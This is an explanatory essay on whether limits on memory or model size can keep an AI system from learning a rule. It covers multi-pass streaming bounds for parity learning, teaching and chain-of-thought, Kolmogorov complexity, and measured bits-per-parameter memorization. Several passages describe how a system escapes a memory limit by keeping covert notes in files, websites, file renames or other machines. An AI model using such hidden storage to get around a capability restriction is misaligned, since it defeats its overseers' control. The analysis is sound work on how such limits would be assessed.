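The theorems explain why no general-purpose method can match the query count of cutting planes with only the memory of gradient descent. But they provide little basis for trying to prevent an AI system from learning something by limiting its optimizer's memory. Gradient descent needs only a few times as much memory as the weights, and solving a convex problem to low accuracy requires no more than that. A memory limit tight enough to stop gradient descent would have to be close to the size of the model.

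## What changes when the learner can reread its data or keep notes?

Raz's parity theorem, like most of the streaming bounds, assumes that a sample is gone unless the learner stores it. Real training data usually stay on a disk, and engineers often train a model in several passes, or epochs, over the same data. *Tight time-space lower bound for constant-pass learning* points out that the one-pass theorem left open whether rereading could make up for a small memory. For parities, a fixed number of passes doesn't help much if the hidden string is long enough. But if the number of passes can grow with the length of the string, a small memory no longer prevents learning.

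### A second pass over the same stream

The theorems about rereading model the learner as a branching program that receives the same stream q times in the same order. Lyu and colleagues use an example to show why a proof cannot simply apply the one-pass argument to each pass. Suppose a learner finds the hidden string during the first pass. It adds the string to the first input, bit by bit modulo 2, stores the sum and forgets everything else. If the hidden string is 101 and the first input is 110, it stores 011. Given only 011, the learner's belief is uniform over all possible hidden strings, because each of them gives this sum with some first input. But when the second pass starts with 110 again, the learner can add 011 to it and recover 101.

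Garg, Raz and Tal (2019), in *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Two-Pass Learning*, give the learner extra memory so that their proof can follow a belief that takes both passes into account. During the second pass, the learner also reruns the first, so it always knows which state it was in at the same point the first time. It also remembers the state in which the first pass ended. These additions roughly triple the memory.

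A learner may also have stored some of the inputs, so in the second pass it knows they are coming and may be fairly sure of their labels. If a label that had probability only 2^(−Δ) appears, the overlap with a target belief can grow by a factor of 2^Δ. The one-pass proof stops whenever an input splits the belief this unevenly, because random inputs rarely do, but stored inputs can do so often.

Garg, Raz and Tal stop only when Δ exceeds √n, so each smaller surprise can double the overlap up to √n times. Reaching a target takes a number of doublings proportional to n, so the proof works only for up to about √n stored inputs of about n bits each, or about n^1.5 bits in total. The theorem is that a two-pass learner needs Ω(n^1.5) bits of memory or 2^(Ω(√n)) samples. For n = 10,000, n^1.5 is one million, while n² is 100 million.

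Lyu and colleagues raised this to Ω(n²) bits or 2^(Ω(n)) samples by keeping a running total of the surprises, where a label with probability 2^(−Δ) adds Δ. Ten labels that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance add as much in total as one label with a chance of 10^(−30), and the two events are equally unlikely. The chance that the total reaches even a small fraction of n is therefore exponentially small, however the surprises are spread out.

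### A correct theorem with no practical reach

Lyu and colleagues extended the result to any number of passes q. A q-pass learner needs n²/c_q bits of memory or exp(n/c_q) samples, where c_q = C·100^(3^q) and C is an unspecified constant. This makes c_q equal to 10^18·C for two passes, 10^54·C for three, and 10^162·C for four.

Suppose C is 1 and the learner makes three passes. Any learner needs n bits to write down the hidden string, and the memory bound of n²/10^54 bits is larger than that only if n exceeds 10^54. The sample bound stays below two until n reaches about 7·10^53. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so nobody could store even one input that long. The theorem shows that three passes cannot remove the barrier for arbitrarily long strings, but it doesn't rule out any learner that could exist.

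The earlier two-pass theorem has the same problem. Its proof suggests a constant below 10^(−10), so the sample bound stays below two until n exceeds 10^24.

The constant grows so quickly because the proof for q passes relies on the theorem for q − 1 passes. The proof first shows that a learner is unlikely to succeed if it starts its last pass in a fixed state. But that state depends on the data the learner read in earlier passes, and bounding how much this dependence can help weakens the result by a large factor with each added pass. The bound becomes trivial at around log log n passes. Lyu and colleagues ask whether c_q could grow only exponentially or polynomially with q. If it were 2^q, three passes would weaken the bound by a factor of 8.

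Bounds for very many passes are hard to prove for a more basic reason. Barrington proved that a program with only five memory states can compute anything a small logical formula can, as long as it may read the input a polynomial number of times. Garg, Raz and Tal note that proving such programs cannot perform some task would therefore also prove that no small formula can. Proving that no small formula can perform an explicit task is a famous open problem.

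Lyu and colleagues also found an algorithm that uses less memory by making more passes over the data. It arranges n samples in a table and divides the table into K × K blocks. Gaussian elimination then takes K steps, and each block depends on at most four blocks from the previous step. The learner recomputes each block from the original samples when it needs it, instead of storing the whole table. This takes on the order of n²/K bits, but each additional step multiplies the number of passes by four. So with q passes, the learner needs O(n²/log q) bits and O(q·n) samples.

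For any fixed q, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the method is hopeless in practice. With the constants in the proof, it needs about 40n²/log₂ q bits, so it uses less memory than economical elimination, which needs n²/4 bits, only if the learner makes more than 2^160 passes.

### Ten passes for a tenth of the memory

Rereading has a simpler effect on the core problem of Brown and colleagues, in which a learner looks for fixed features in many groups. Their lower bound on memory for one pass was about d·κ²/N bits. *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) confirmed their conjecture about learners that reread, showing that with L passes the bound becomes d·κ²/(N·L), up to logarithmic factors.

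In the example with 1,000 groups and 10,000 features, ten passes over the same 30,000 samples save as much memory as 300,000 fresh samples. The learner tracks 1,000 features per group in each pass, so it needs about 2 million bits instead of 20 million. With 100 passes, it needs about 215,000 bits. Either way, it finds the same list of fixed features as the one-pass learner. The data take about 38 megabytes, so a hundred passes are easy.

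The proof needs a new version of information cost, because rereading makes the samples depend on one another. Suppose the stream contains two coin flips, and after the first pass the learner remembers only whether they match. When it sees the first flip again, it can work out the second before seeing it. *A New Information Complexity Measure for Multi-pass Streaming with Applications* (Braverman, Garg and colleagues, 2024) handles this by fixing the memory states from earlier passes at two points in the stream. Given those states, the samples between the two points are independent of the other samples.

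Let M_{i,r} be the memory after sample i in pass r. The cost adds up these terms over all passes r, moments i and samples X_k:

- for samples that have already arrived in this pass (k ≤ i), I(M_{i,r} ; X_k | M_{k−1,≤r}, M_{i,≤r−1})
- for samples still to come in this pass (k > i), I(M_{i,r} ; X_k | M_{k−1,≤r−1}, M_{i,≤r−1})

The subscript "≤r" stands for the memory at that point in every pass up to r. Each term measures how much information the current memory contains about a sample beyond what is in those fixed states. Braverman and colleagues show that the total is at most 2·L·S·N for a learner with S bits. Solving the core problem with k groups requires a total of at least order k²·d when few features are fixed, so the learner needs on the order of k²·d/(L·N) bits.

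Kazemi and Jog found a small error in Li and colleagues' theorem about telling two coins apart. The theorem has δ² where the proof supports only δ³, with δ measuring how much better than guessing the learner does. The error makes no difference when δ is a constant, as it is in the core problem.

Other statistical problems follow the same pattern. Braverman and colleagues proved that finding the majority among n random bits in L passes takes on the order of log(n)/L bits of memory. In *Multi-Pass Streaming Lower Bounds for Uniformity Testing*, Li and Lyu (2025) studied how to tell whether 2m outcomes are all equally likely or each pair of outcomes is lopsided by a small relative amount ε. They showed that passes times memory times samples must be at least about m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a million pairs and ε = 0.1, this product must be at least about 10^8. A known one-pass method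 uses very little memory and about 10^8 samples, so making ten passes with the same memory could reduce the number of samples at most about tenfold.

### Solving equations with very little workspace

A program that can reread the samples can learn a parity with far less than n² bits of memory. Circuits with a depth on the order of log² n can solve n linear equations. A program can evaluate such a circuit by recomputing each gate's inputs instead of storing them, which takes only a few bits per level. A workspace on the order of log² n bits is therefore enough, plus n bits if the program has to store the answer. For n = 1,000, log² n is about 100.

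But this recomputation can require up to 2^100 readings of the input for a circuit with 100 levels. Lyu and colleagues combine these circuits with Barrington's theorem to get a learner that uses O(n) bits of memory and n^(O(log n)) passes.

A method that Douglas Wiedemann published in 1986 needs only about 3n passes. Let A be the table whose rows are n inputs, and let b be the string of their labels, so that the hidden string x satisfies Ax = b. The method uses A only to compute products Av, where v is a string of n bits. The i-th bit of Av is the parity of the bits of v at the positions where input i has a 1. The learner can compute Av in one pass with 2n bits of memory, by storing v and filling in one bit of Av per sample.

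The method starts with b and multiplies by A again and again. The earlier three-bit example included the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with labels 1, 1 and 0, so b is 110. The results are:

| String | Value | First bit |
|---|---|---|
| b | 110 | 1 |
| Ab | 010 | 0 |
| A²b | 111 | 1 |
| A³b | 001 | 0 |
| A⁴b | 011 | 0 |
| A⁵b | 100 | 1 |

Here b, A²b and A³b add up to 000, so b equals A²b + A³b, which is A times (Ab + A²b). The hidden string x is therefore Ab + A²b = 010 + 111 = 101. Such a relation always exists, because n + 1 strings of n bits cannot all be independent. If the equations have only one solution, the shortest relation includes b, so the learner can find x in the same way.

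Storing all these strings would take about n² bits again, so the learner keeps only a short fingerprint of each string, such as its first bit. Any relation between the strings also holds between their fingerprints. In the table, each first bit from the fourth row on is the sum of the bits one row and three rows above it. The standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds the shortest rule of this kind from 2n fingerprints. The learner then makes about n more passes to recompute the strings and add up the ones it needs.

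A single-bit fingerprint can miss part of the relation when n is large. The learner can instead use a random combination of the string's bits in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the field has at least 100n elements, the fingerprints show the full relation with probability at least 99 percent. Each fingerprint then takes a little more than log₂ n bits, and the method needs on the order of n·log n bits in total.

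For n = 10,000, the fingerprints are 20 bits long, and the learner needs about a million bits, or 130 kilobytes. The 10,000 samples take up 12.5 megabytes on disk. Reading them 30,000 times at a gigabyte per second takes about six minutes. A random set of 10,000 equations has a unique solution only about 29 percent of the time, so on average the learner has to try three or four sets, checking each answer against other samples. Raz's 2016 proof shows that a learner that could read the stream only once would need more than 2^166 samples, even with 4 million bits of memory.

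The disk holds the equations that a one-pass learner would have to keep in working memory, so the two results are consistent. A program that can reread a few dozen megabytes of samples can therefore learn a parity despite a limit on its working memory.

The learner can also multiply s strings in each pass, which takes about 3n/s passes and on the order of s·n bits, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 300 passes. With q passes, this method uses roughly n²/q bits. Lyu and colleagues ask whether about n^1.9 bits could be enough if the number of passes grows more slowly than any power of n.

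### When old data come back in random order

Training programs often shuffle their data, so samples don't return in a fixed order. An extreme case is the random-query model, in which the program sees a random bit of a fixed n-bit string at each step. The program can compute any function of the string by storing all of it, so the product of time and memory never needs to exceed about n², up to a logarithmic factor.

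Some functions need much less than this. Checking whether every bit is 1 takes only one bit of memory and about n·log n steps. Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy proved that other functions need almost the full n², including Equality, which asks whether two n-bit strings are the same. Earlier lower bounds for Equality were only of order n. The new proof uses the fact that the program must remember each bit it sees of one string until the matching bit of the other string appears, which takes on the order of n steps.

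A program with about 1,000 bits of memory can compare two strings of a million bits each by checking a few hundred positions at a time. It finishes, but it takes thousands of times as long as a program that stores everything.

Wiedemann's method also works on shuffled data, provided each sample comes with its number in the file. A learner that draws at random from 10,000 samples needs about 98,000 draws on average to see them all, so each multiplication takes about ten times as long as with an ordered pass.

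### Files, databases and other machines

So far, the learner could read the stored data but not change them. A file it can write to is part of its working memory. For n = 1,000, a program with 5 kilobytes of memory, Raz's threshold, can still learn a parity by economical elimination if it also has a 31-kilobyte scratch file. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the file brings the program's working memory to 36 kilobytes.

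The same is true of a database, or of messages that the program sends to another system and can retrieve later. Memory on other machines counts too. About 32 machines with a kilobyte each can together hold all the equations and pass each new sample around. Each machine is below the threshold, but their total memory is well above it, so a lower bound has to use the total for all the machines that exchange information.

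A program can keep notes without writing any text. If it can rename one of 1,024 files, it can store ten bits by choosing which one to rename. The program's position in a read-only file is also a kind of memory, though it takes only log₂ N bits for a file with N samples.

To apply a one-pass bound to a real system, someone would have to count all the storage the system can use and confirm that it cannot retrieve old samples. Both are impractical for a program with unrestricted internet access, because it can store notes on any website that accepts and later displays text, and it can download public data again at any time.

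## Do questions, teaching or prior knowledge remove the barrier?

Raz's parity theorem assumes that the inputs are random and that the learner starts with no information about the hidden string. If either assumption fails, a learner may be able to find the string with little more memory than is needed to store it.

### Asking about one position at a time

A learner that can choose an input and ask for its label (a membership query) can find the hidden string one bit at a time. It asks about 1000…0, whose label is the first bit of the string, then about 0100…0, and so on. A 1,000-bit string takes 1,000 questions and 1,000 bits of memory, plus a 10-bit counter. With random inputs, a learner with ten times as much memory would need at least 2^66 samples.

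With random inputs, a learner needs an enormous number of memory states that hold a lot of information about the hidden string, because it almost never reaches any particular one. A learner that always asks the same n questions needs only 2^n final states, one for each possible hidden string, and it always ends in the right one.

Wrong answers don't bring the barrier back. If each answer is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the learner can ask about each position 600 times and take the majority answer. For a 1,000-bit string, this takes 600,000 questions and finds the whole string with probability above 99 percent. It adds only a 10-bit tally and a 10-bit counter to the memory.

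Questions also work for quadratic rules, which add up products of two input bits. The learner first asks about inputs with a single 1 to find the terms that involve only one bit, then about inputs with two 1s to find the rest. For 100-bit inputs, 5,050 questions are enough. Beame and colleagues describe a low-memory learner that waits for these inputs to appear in a random stream, which takes exponentially long.

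All this requires a learner that can make up its own inputs. If random inputs arrive without labels and the learner can only choose which ones to have labelled, Raz's bound still holds, because a learner given every label could do the same thing by ignoring the labels it wouldn't have requested. The minimum number of samples then counts every input the learner sees, including those it skips. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) lets learners ask for more information about random points than their labels, with the aim of reaching any accuracy while storing only a fixed number of points.

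### Helpful data

A teacher who sends the n inputs with a single 1 removes the barrier as well as questions do. The order doesn't matter much. Beame and colleagues note that if each sample uses one of these n inputs chosen at random, the learner needs on the order of n bits of memory and n·log n samples. For n = 1,000, that is about 7,500 samples on average.

A learner can succeed even if only a very small share of samples is helpful. If one sample in a million has a single 1 and the rest are random, the learner can skip the others and finish after about 7.5 billion samples. It may not need a teacher if ones are rare in the data. When each input bit is 1 with probability 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, about 37 percent of inputs have a single 1, and the learner needs only about 20,000 samples.

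Another option is to teach the string in stages. In stage i, the first i bits of each input are random and all later bits are 0. The learner already knows the first i − 1 bits of the hidden string from earlier stages, so the next input with a 1 in position i reveals bit i. Each stage takes two samples on average, or 2,000 in total for n = 1,000. A teacher who knows the hidden string can teach it with one sample by sending the string itself as the input, as long as the learner knows to expect this.

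Restricting the inputs doesn't always remove the memory barrier, though. Beame and colleagues point out that learning a quadratic rule amounts to learning a parity from a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. If the quadratic rule takes 100-bit inputs, the parity's hidden string has 5,050 bits, but only 2^100 of the parity's 2^5050 possible inputs ever occur. Their lower bound shows that the barrier remains in this case.

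### Knowing something in advance

As in the earlier example, a learner that knows exactly three of 1,000 positions matter can test every triple with 34 bits of memory and about 170 million samples. The same method works for any known list of K candidates, however many positions each candidate includes. It needs about K samples and about log₂ K bits of memory, plus a small counter. The list can be part of the program, which doesn't count as working memory.

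A learner that can also choose its inputs needs only 30 questions to find the three positions. It can use the 30 parity checks of a standard error-correcting code (a BCH code of length 1,023) as its questions, because each possible set of three positions gives a different pattern of results.

With ten relevant positions, there are 2.6·10^23 candidates, and testing them at a billion samples a second would take about 8 million years. Methods that use more memory are faster, but the lower bounds for sparse parities show that the barrier returns as the number of relevant positions grows.

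The barrier also remains if the learner knows part of a random string. The learner can subtract the contribution of the known bits from each label, which leaves a parity problem on the unknown bits. If the learner knows 500 of 1,000 bits, the n²/25 memory threshold falls from 40,000 bits to 10,000.

### Why gradient training struggles

Neural networks have trouble learning parities for a different reason. Each training step follows a gradient, which is an average over many samples and so resembles a statistical query. Such averages give almost no information about which parity is correct, because every wrong parity matches the label exactly half the time.

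*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) restates a 2017 bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on how much the gradient can depend on the hidden rule. For H possible rules, no two of them correlated, the variance of the gradient across rules is at most 1/H times the square of a bound on the size of the model's own gradient. There are about 1.8·10^18 ways to choose 32 relevant positions out of 64, so changing the hidden rule typically changes the gradient by only about a billionth of that size. The random error in an average over 100,000 samples is millions of times larger, at roughly 0.3 percent.

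Kim and Suzuki proved that a method that makes polynomially many gradient requests can do almost no better than giving the same answer for every input, even with exponentially many samples. This holds when the number of relevant positions is proportional to the input length and an adversary chooses exponentially small errors in the gradients.

A network can fail to learn parities even when it has enough memory. Kim and Suzuki trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on parities of 32 out of 64 bits. Without help, it learned nothing from 350 passes over the same 100,000 samples, although its roughly 2,400 trainable attention weights would take up about 78,000 bits at 32 bits each. Economical elimination solves the problem with about 1,000 bits and 130 samples, because it combines individual samples instead of averaging over them. Kim and Suzuki note that stochastic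 gradient descent can in principle also learn parities in polynomial time, since a network can be designed to carry out such an algorithm during training.

When only a few positions matter, ordinary training works. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four relevant positions. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The hardest case, with four relevant positions out of 30, had 27,405 possible sets of positions.

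In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then rose suddenly. The networks were learning during that time, not guessing at random until they got lucky. In a simple case where all weights start equal, the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions. With three relevant positions out of 50, the gap is on the order of 1/50, and detecting it takes on the order of 2,500 samples. The relevant weights can therefore grow steadily long before accuracy improves.

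Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a trade-off between four resources. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of training steps, τ the error in each gradient (again adversarial) and δ a probability. If r·T/(τ²·δ) is at most half the number of possible sets of positions, then for some hidden set, training is independent of that set with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with ten relevant positions out of 1,000, a network with 1,000 weights and gradient errors of 0.01 can, with probability at least one half, make no progress for about 6·10^15 steps. With three relevant positions, the bound guarantees this for only four steps.

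They also trained about 200,000 networks, with hidden layers of 10 to 100,000 units and datasets of 100 to a million samples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data. Their theoretical explanation is that each unit starts with a random selection of positions, so a wider network is more likely to contain a unit with a lucky selection. The extra units therefore help by searching in parallel rather than by storing samples.

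### Showing the intermediate steps

Parities become much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Language models often write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Kim and Suzuki split a parity into steps. The first steps each combine two relevant bits, later steps each combine two earlier results, and the last step gives the answer. To learn a first step in the 64-bit problem, the model has to find the right pair of bits among 2,016. If bits and labels are written as +1 or −1, the product of the two bits and the step's label is always 1 for the correct pair and averages zero for other pairs, which gives a clear signal in the gradient.

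One theorem covers training in which the model always sees the correct earlier steps. For any ε > 0 and large enough d, a one-layer transformer learns any parity on d bits in a single gradient step, using on the order of d^(2+ε) samples. The error is of order d^(−ε/8), and the probability of failure is at most exp(−d^(ε/2)). If the model has to build on its own earlier steps, log₂ k gradient steps are enough for k relevant positions, provided that a filter blocks steps built on uninformative results. In an experiment with 32 relevant positions out of 64, training succeeded with either the correct earlier steps or the filter, but failed when it had neither.

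Intermediate steps remove the memory barrier too. Suppose each sample also lists the running parity after each relevant position. Two consecutive parities differ exactly when the newly added input bit is 1, so at each step the learner only has to find which input bit matches the difference. With 500 relevant positions out of 1,000, a learner can find them one at a time by testing each position in turn. This takes about half a million samples and little more than 1,000 bits of memory.

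Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the steps itself and learns from rewards. If it is rewarded for each good step, the model can learn the whole chain in one update. If only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient again contains almost no information about the hidden rule. For the parity of all input bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also derives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them.

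A model can later learn to skip the steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified transformer that first learns from all the running parities, which are then removed one by one during training. With on the order of d³ samples per stage, up to a logarithmic factor, the final model computes the parity directly and is right on every input. In an experiment with 12 relevant positions out of 25 and 10 percent wrong labels, an ordinary two-layer network failed when trained directly but succeeded when the training data initially included the running parities as hints and gradually dropped them. Mixing samples with different numbers of hints, in no fixed order, also worked.

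The design of the models in these theorems makes learning considerably easier. For example, Tsilivis and colleagues build in a function that turns a sum into a parity, so their model only has to learn which positions to add up.

### Learning in stages

Staged training can work even when the training data give only the final label, with no intermediate answers. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on parities of 10 out of 20 bits. Each stage let one more input bit vary, as in the staged teaching described above, and let the model generate one more internal step before answering. Over 20 runs, average accuracy stayed near 100 percent through all 20 stages. Without the internal steps, it fell steadily as more bits varied, and with neither the stages nor the steps, it stayed at 50 percent.

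Their theorem explains part of this. It assumes that the latest internal step already contains the exact parity of the earlier bits. One large gradient update then has at least a one in four chance of putting at least 99 percent of the model's attention on that step. In their experiments, preserving earlier steps sometimes required extra measures, such as returning to a stage the model had begun to forget.

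*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why training in stages helps so much in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has to pick 10 relevant positions out of 100 in order, and then stop. Picking at random, it gets the whole chain right about once in 10^22 tries. If it has already learned the first nine, it finds the tenth about once in 100 tries. Training on progressively longer chains, or with progressively fewer hints, therefore reduces the number of tries needed from exponential to polynomial. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same idea in a task made of many small parities, where revealing part of the answer turns a three-bit parity into an easier two-bit one.

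Even an accidental bias in the data can help a system learn. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn parities when the input distribution reveals which positions are relevant.

### How much help can the bound tolerate?

An AI agent that runs experiments chooses its own inputs. If it asks people for help, it has teachers, and if it searches the web, it may find worked examples or the answer. Its data aren't a random stream, so the parity theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

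A learner's chance of success is still provably limited when it gets a small amount of help. Suppose a learner receives a random stream and may also ask A yes-or-no questions about the hidden string, including questions about inputs of its choice. Another learner could guess the answers instead, and would get them all right with probability 2^(−A). The questions can therefore raise the chance of success by at most a factor of 2^A. The same limit applies to any A-bit hint, and to any prior that makes no string more than 2^A times as likely as a uniform prior does.

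For n = 10,000 and 4 million bits of memory, Raz's 2016 proof limits the chance of success to about 2^(−166), up to a constant factor, even after 2^166 samples. With 100 questions, the limit is still about 2^(−66), but beyond 166 questions the argument gives no limit. A learner that asks about 6,000 positions can succeed, because elimination can then find the remaining 4,000 bits from about 8,000 random samples within the 4 million bits of memory. The number of questions needed to break the barrier is therefore between 166 and 6,000. Anyone relying on the proved limit would have to ensure that the learner gets less than 166 bits of outside information about the hidden string, which is about 21 bytes of text.

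## How much does a model's size limit what it can know?

Questions, teachers and prior knowledge make a rule easier to find, but the learner still has to store it. The size of the finished model therefore sets a limit that no help during training can remove. The basic version of this limit follows from counting.

### Counting files

Suppose a fixed program runs a model whose weights fill a file of b bits. There are 2^b possible files, so the program can produce at most 2^b different behaviours. If a concept class has 2^κ rules and κ is greater than b, some rules match no file. If κ exceeds b by 100, at most one rule in 2^100 matches a file.

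For parities, accepting approximate answers barely reduces the file size needed. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so no file can predict both with more than 75 percent accuracy. Even at 51 percent accuracy, one file can predict at most 2,500 parities, because its correlation with each of them must be at least 0.02 and the squares of its correlations with all parities add up to 1. Accepting 51 percent accuracy therefore saves only about 11 bits.

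A counting argument also limits how many unrelated facts a model can hold. Suppose a model has to answer a billion yes-or-no questions, and coin tosses decided the correct answers. With n questions, any one set of answers is at least 90 percent right for only about 2^(0.47n) of the 2^n possible answer keys. A model that gets 90 percent right on a typical key therefore needs a file of at least 0.53 billion bits, or about 66 megabytes.

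Unlike the streaming theorems, this bound holds however the learner gets its data. Even if the learner rereads the stream, chooses its own inputs or receives the rule from a teacher, a randomly chosen rule will almost never fit in a file that is 100 bits too short. The bound assumes that the running system has no other storage. A database or a long prompt adds to the b bits.

### Some rule and this rule

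The counting bound shows that a model of limited size can't represent most rules in a large class, but it doesn't identify any of those rules. Any single rule can be written into the program that runs the model's file, and then even an empty file is enough. For example, almost every string of a billion bits takes about a billion bits to store. The first billion binary digits of π look just as patternless, but a program of a few hundred bytes can compute them.

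Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a general version of this argument. If a program generates an infinite sequence of bits, a predictor can contain that program, run it until it produces the next bit, and output that bit. This predictor is always right and is only a fixed amount longer than the program.

Any minimum size for a system that knows one particular rule must count both the model's file and the program that runs it. When both are counted, the only minimum that applies to every possible system is the length of the rule's shortest description.

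### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program can begin with a translator from one language to another. A rule on finitely many inputs also has a Kolmogorov complexity, because its labels form a string. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs.

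A short program that prints a string is enough to show that the string has low complexity. Showing that a particular string has high complexity is much harder. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for every consistent formal system able to reason about programs, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any specific string x.

The proof uses a program that goes through all proofs in the formal system one by one. When it finds a proof that a specific string has complexity above L, it prints that string and stops. Suppose the rules of the system and the search code take 10,000 bits, and L is 11,000. Writing down L adds at most about 30 bits, so the program is about 10,030 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print. So if the system is consistent, it contains no such proof.

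The same obstacle applies to skills. Suppose someone has a program and a proof that it performs a task. Any short description of that program, plus an instruction to run the result, would also be a short program for the task. So a proof that every program for the task is longer than L bits would also prove that this program's complexity, the length of its shortest description, is nearly L or more. By Chaitin's theorem, no such proof exists once L is large enough, which in this example means a little over a kilobyte.

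Chaitin's theorem still allows several kinds of proof. If coin tosses generate a string, we can prove that it will almost certainly have high complexity, but not that the string that came up does. We can also test a particular model on a particular input, because the theorem only limits proofs about all programs up to a given length.

The most important exception is when running time is limited, as it is for real AI systems. We can then check, in principle, that no program of at most b bits prints x within T steps by running every such program for T steps. But for b = 100 there are about 2.5·10^30 programs, and testing a billion per second would take 80 trillion years. A cleverer proof could avoid this search, but proving that no small, fast program can perform an explicit task is a problem of the same kind as the famous open problem about small formulas.

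### Strong predictors must be complex

Legg asked whether a simple program could be a very general learner. In his model, a predictor reads the first n bits of a sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. But every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess.

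A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below n, which contradicts the assumption that it can learn all such sequences. Legg also describes a predictor of nearly this minimum size. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate an infinite sequence, which takes about n + 2·log₂ n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough output, then uses one that agrees with the data so far to predict what comes next.

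Another of Legg's theorems resembles Chaitin's. A formal system cannot prove that any specific predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n once n passes a certain limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

Despite these results, a small file can contain a very general learning method, provided that the method has enough time and somewhere to keep what it learns. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all large enough n. This predictor tries all short programs, which is very slow. After 50 bits, it would run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or about 5·10^30 steps.

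### How many bits a parameter holds

A model with 16-bit parameters cannot hold more than 16 bits per parameter, and in experiments, trained models have stored much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They calculated how many bits each model needed to know these facts as accurately as it did.

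With enough training, the models stored about two bits per parameter, across different sizes and designs. The random attributes of one person contain about 47 bits, so each person took up roughly 23 parameters. Reaching this capacity required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored only one bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

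In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with no patterns. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The probability a trained model assigns to a sequence determines how far a standard compression method can shrink that sequence using the model. If it shrinks from 704 bits to 100, the model has memorized 604 bits of it.

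As the amount of data grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only 9 percent. Morris and colleagues summarize the capacity as about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured it in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to much larger models is an extrapolation.

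At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 450 megabytes. An uncompressed one-megabyte text, roughly the length of two novels, would take up 0.22 percent of that. A size limit would have to be extremely tight to prevent a model from memorizing such a text.

### Newer measurements

Later experiments measured about half a bit to four bits per parameter, depending on the data and the training method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token test on a 2.2-million-parameter model and measured 3.95 bits per parameter. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model. On the same model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

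An adapter with only 550,000 parameters stored about 170 kilobytes of random data when added to a language model with half a billion parameters. A limit on a model's size therefore has to include any adapters that users can add.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured a memorization capacity of only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained models on random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others, and counted a sequence as memorized when the model predicted 90 percent of its bits. They also found that models get faster at memorizing with practice. After training on one set of random sequences, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after seeing them once. Keeping information rare in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't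 store it.

One result seems at first to contradict the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and found that the number of facts a model can store grows exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers represent each token. Storing 49,920 facts instead of 45 raised the required width only from about 3 to 19.

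However, these models also have a table with a separate row for each person, place or relation, and this table grows with the number of facts. It contained 99 percent of the largest model's parameters. With the table's parameters included, Basareh and colleagues measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, close to the 2024 figure.

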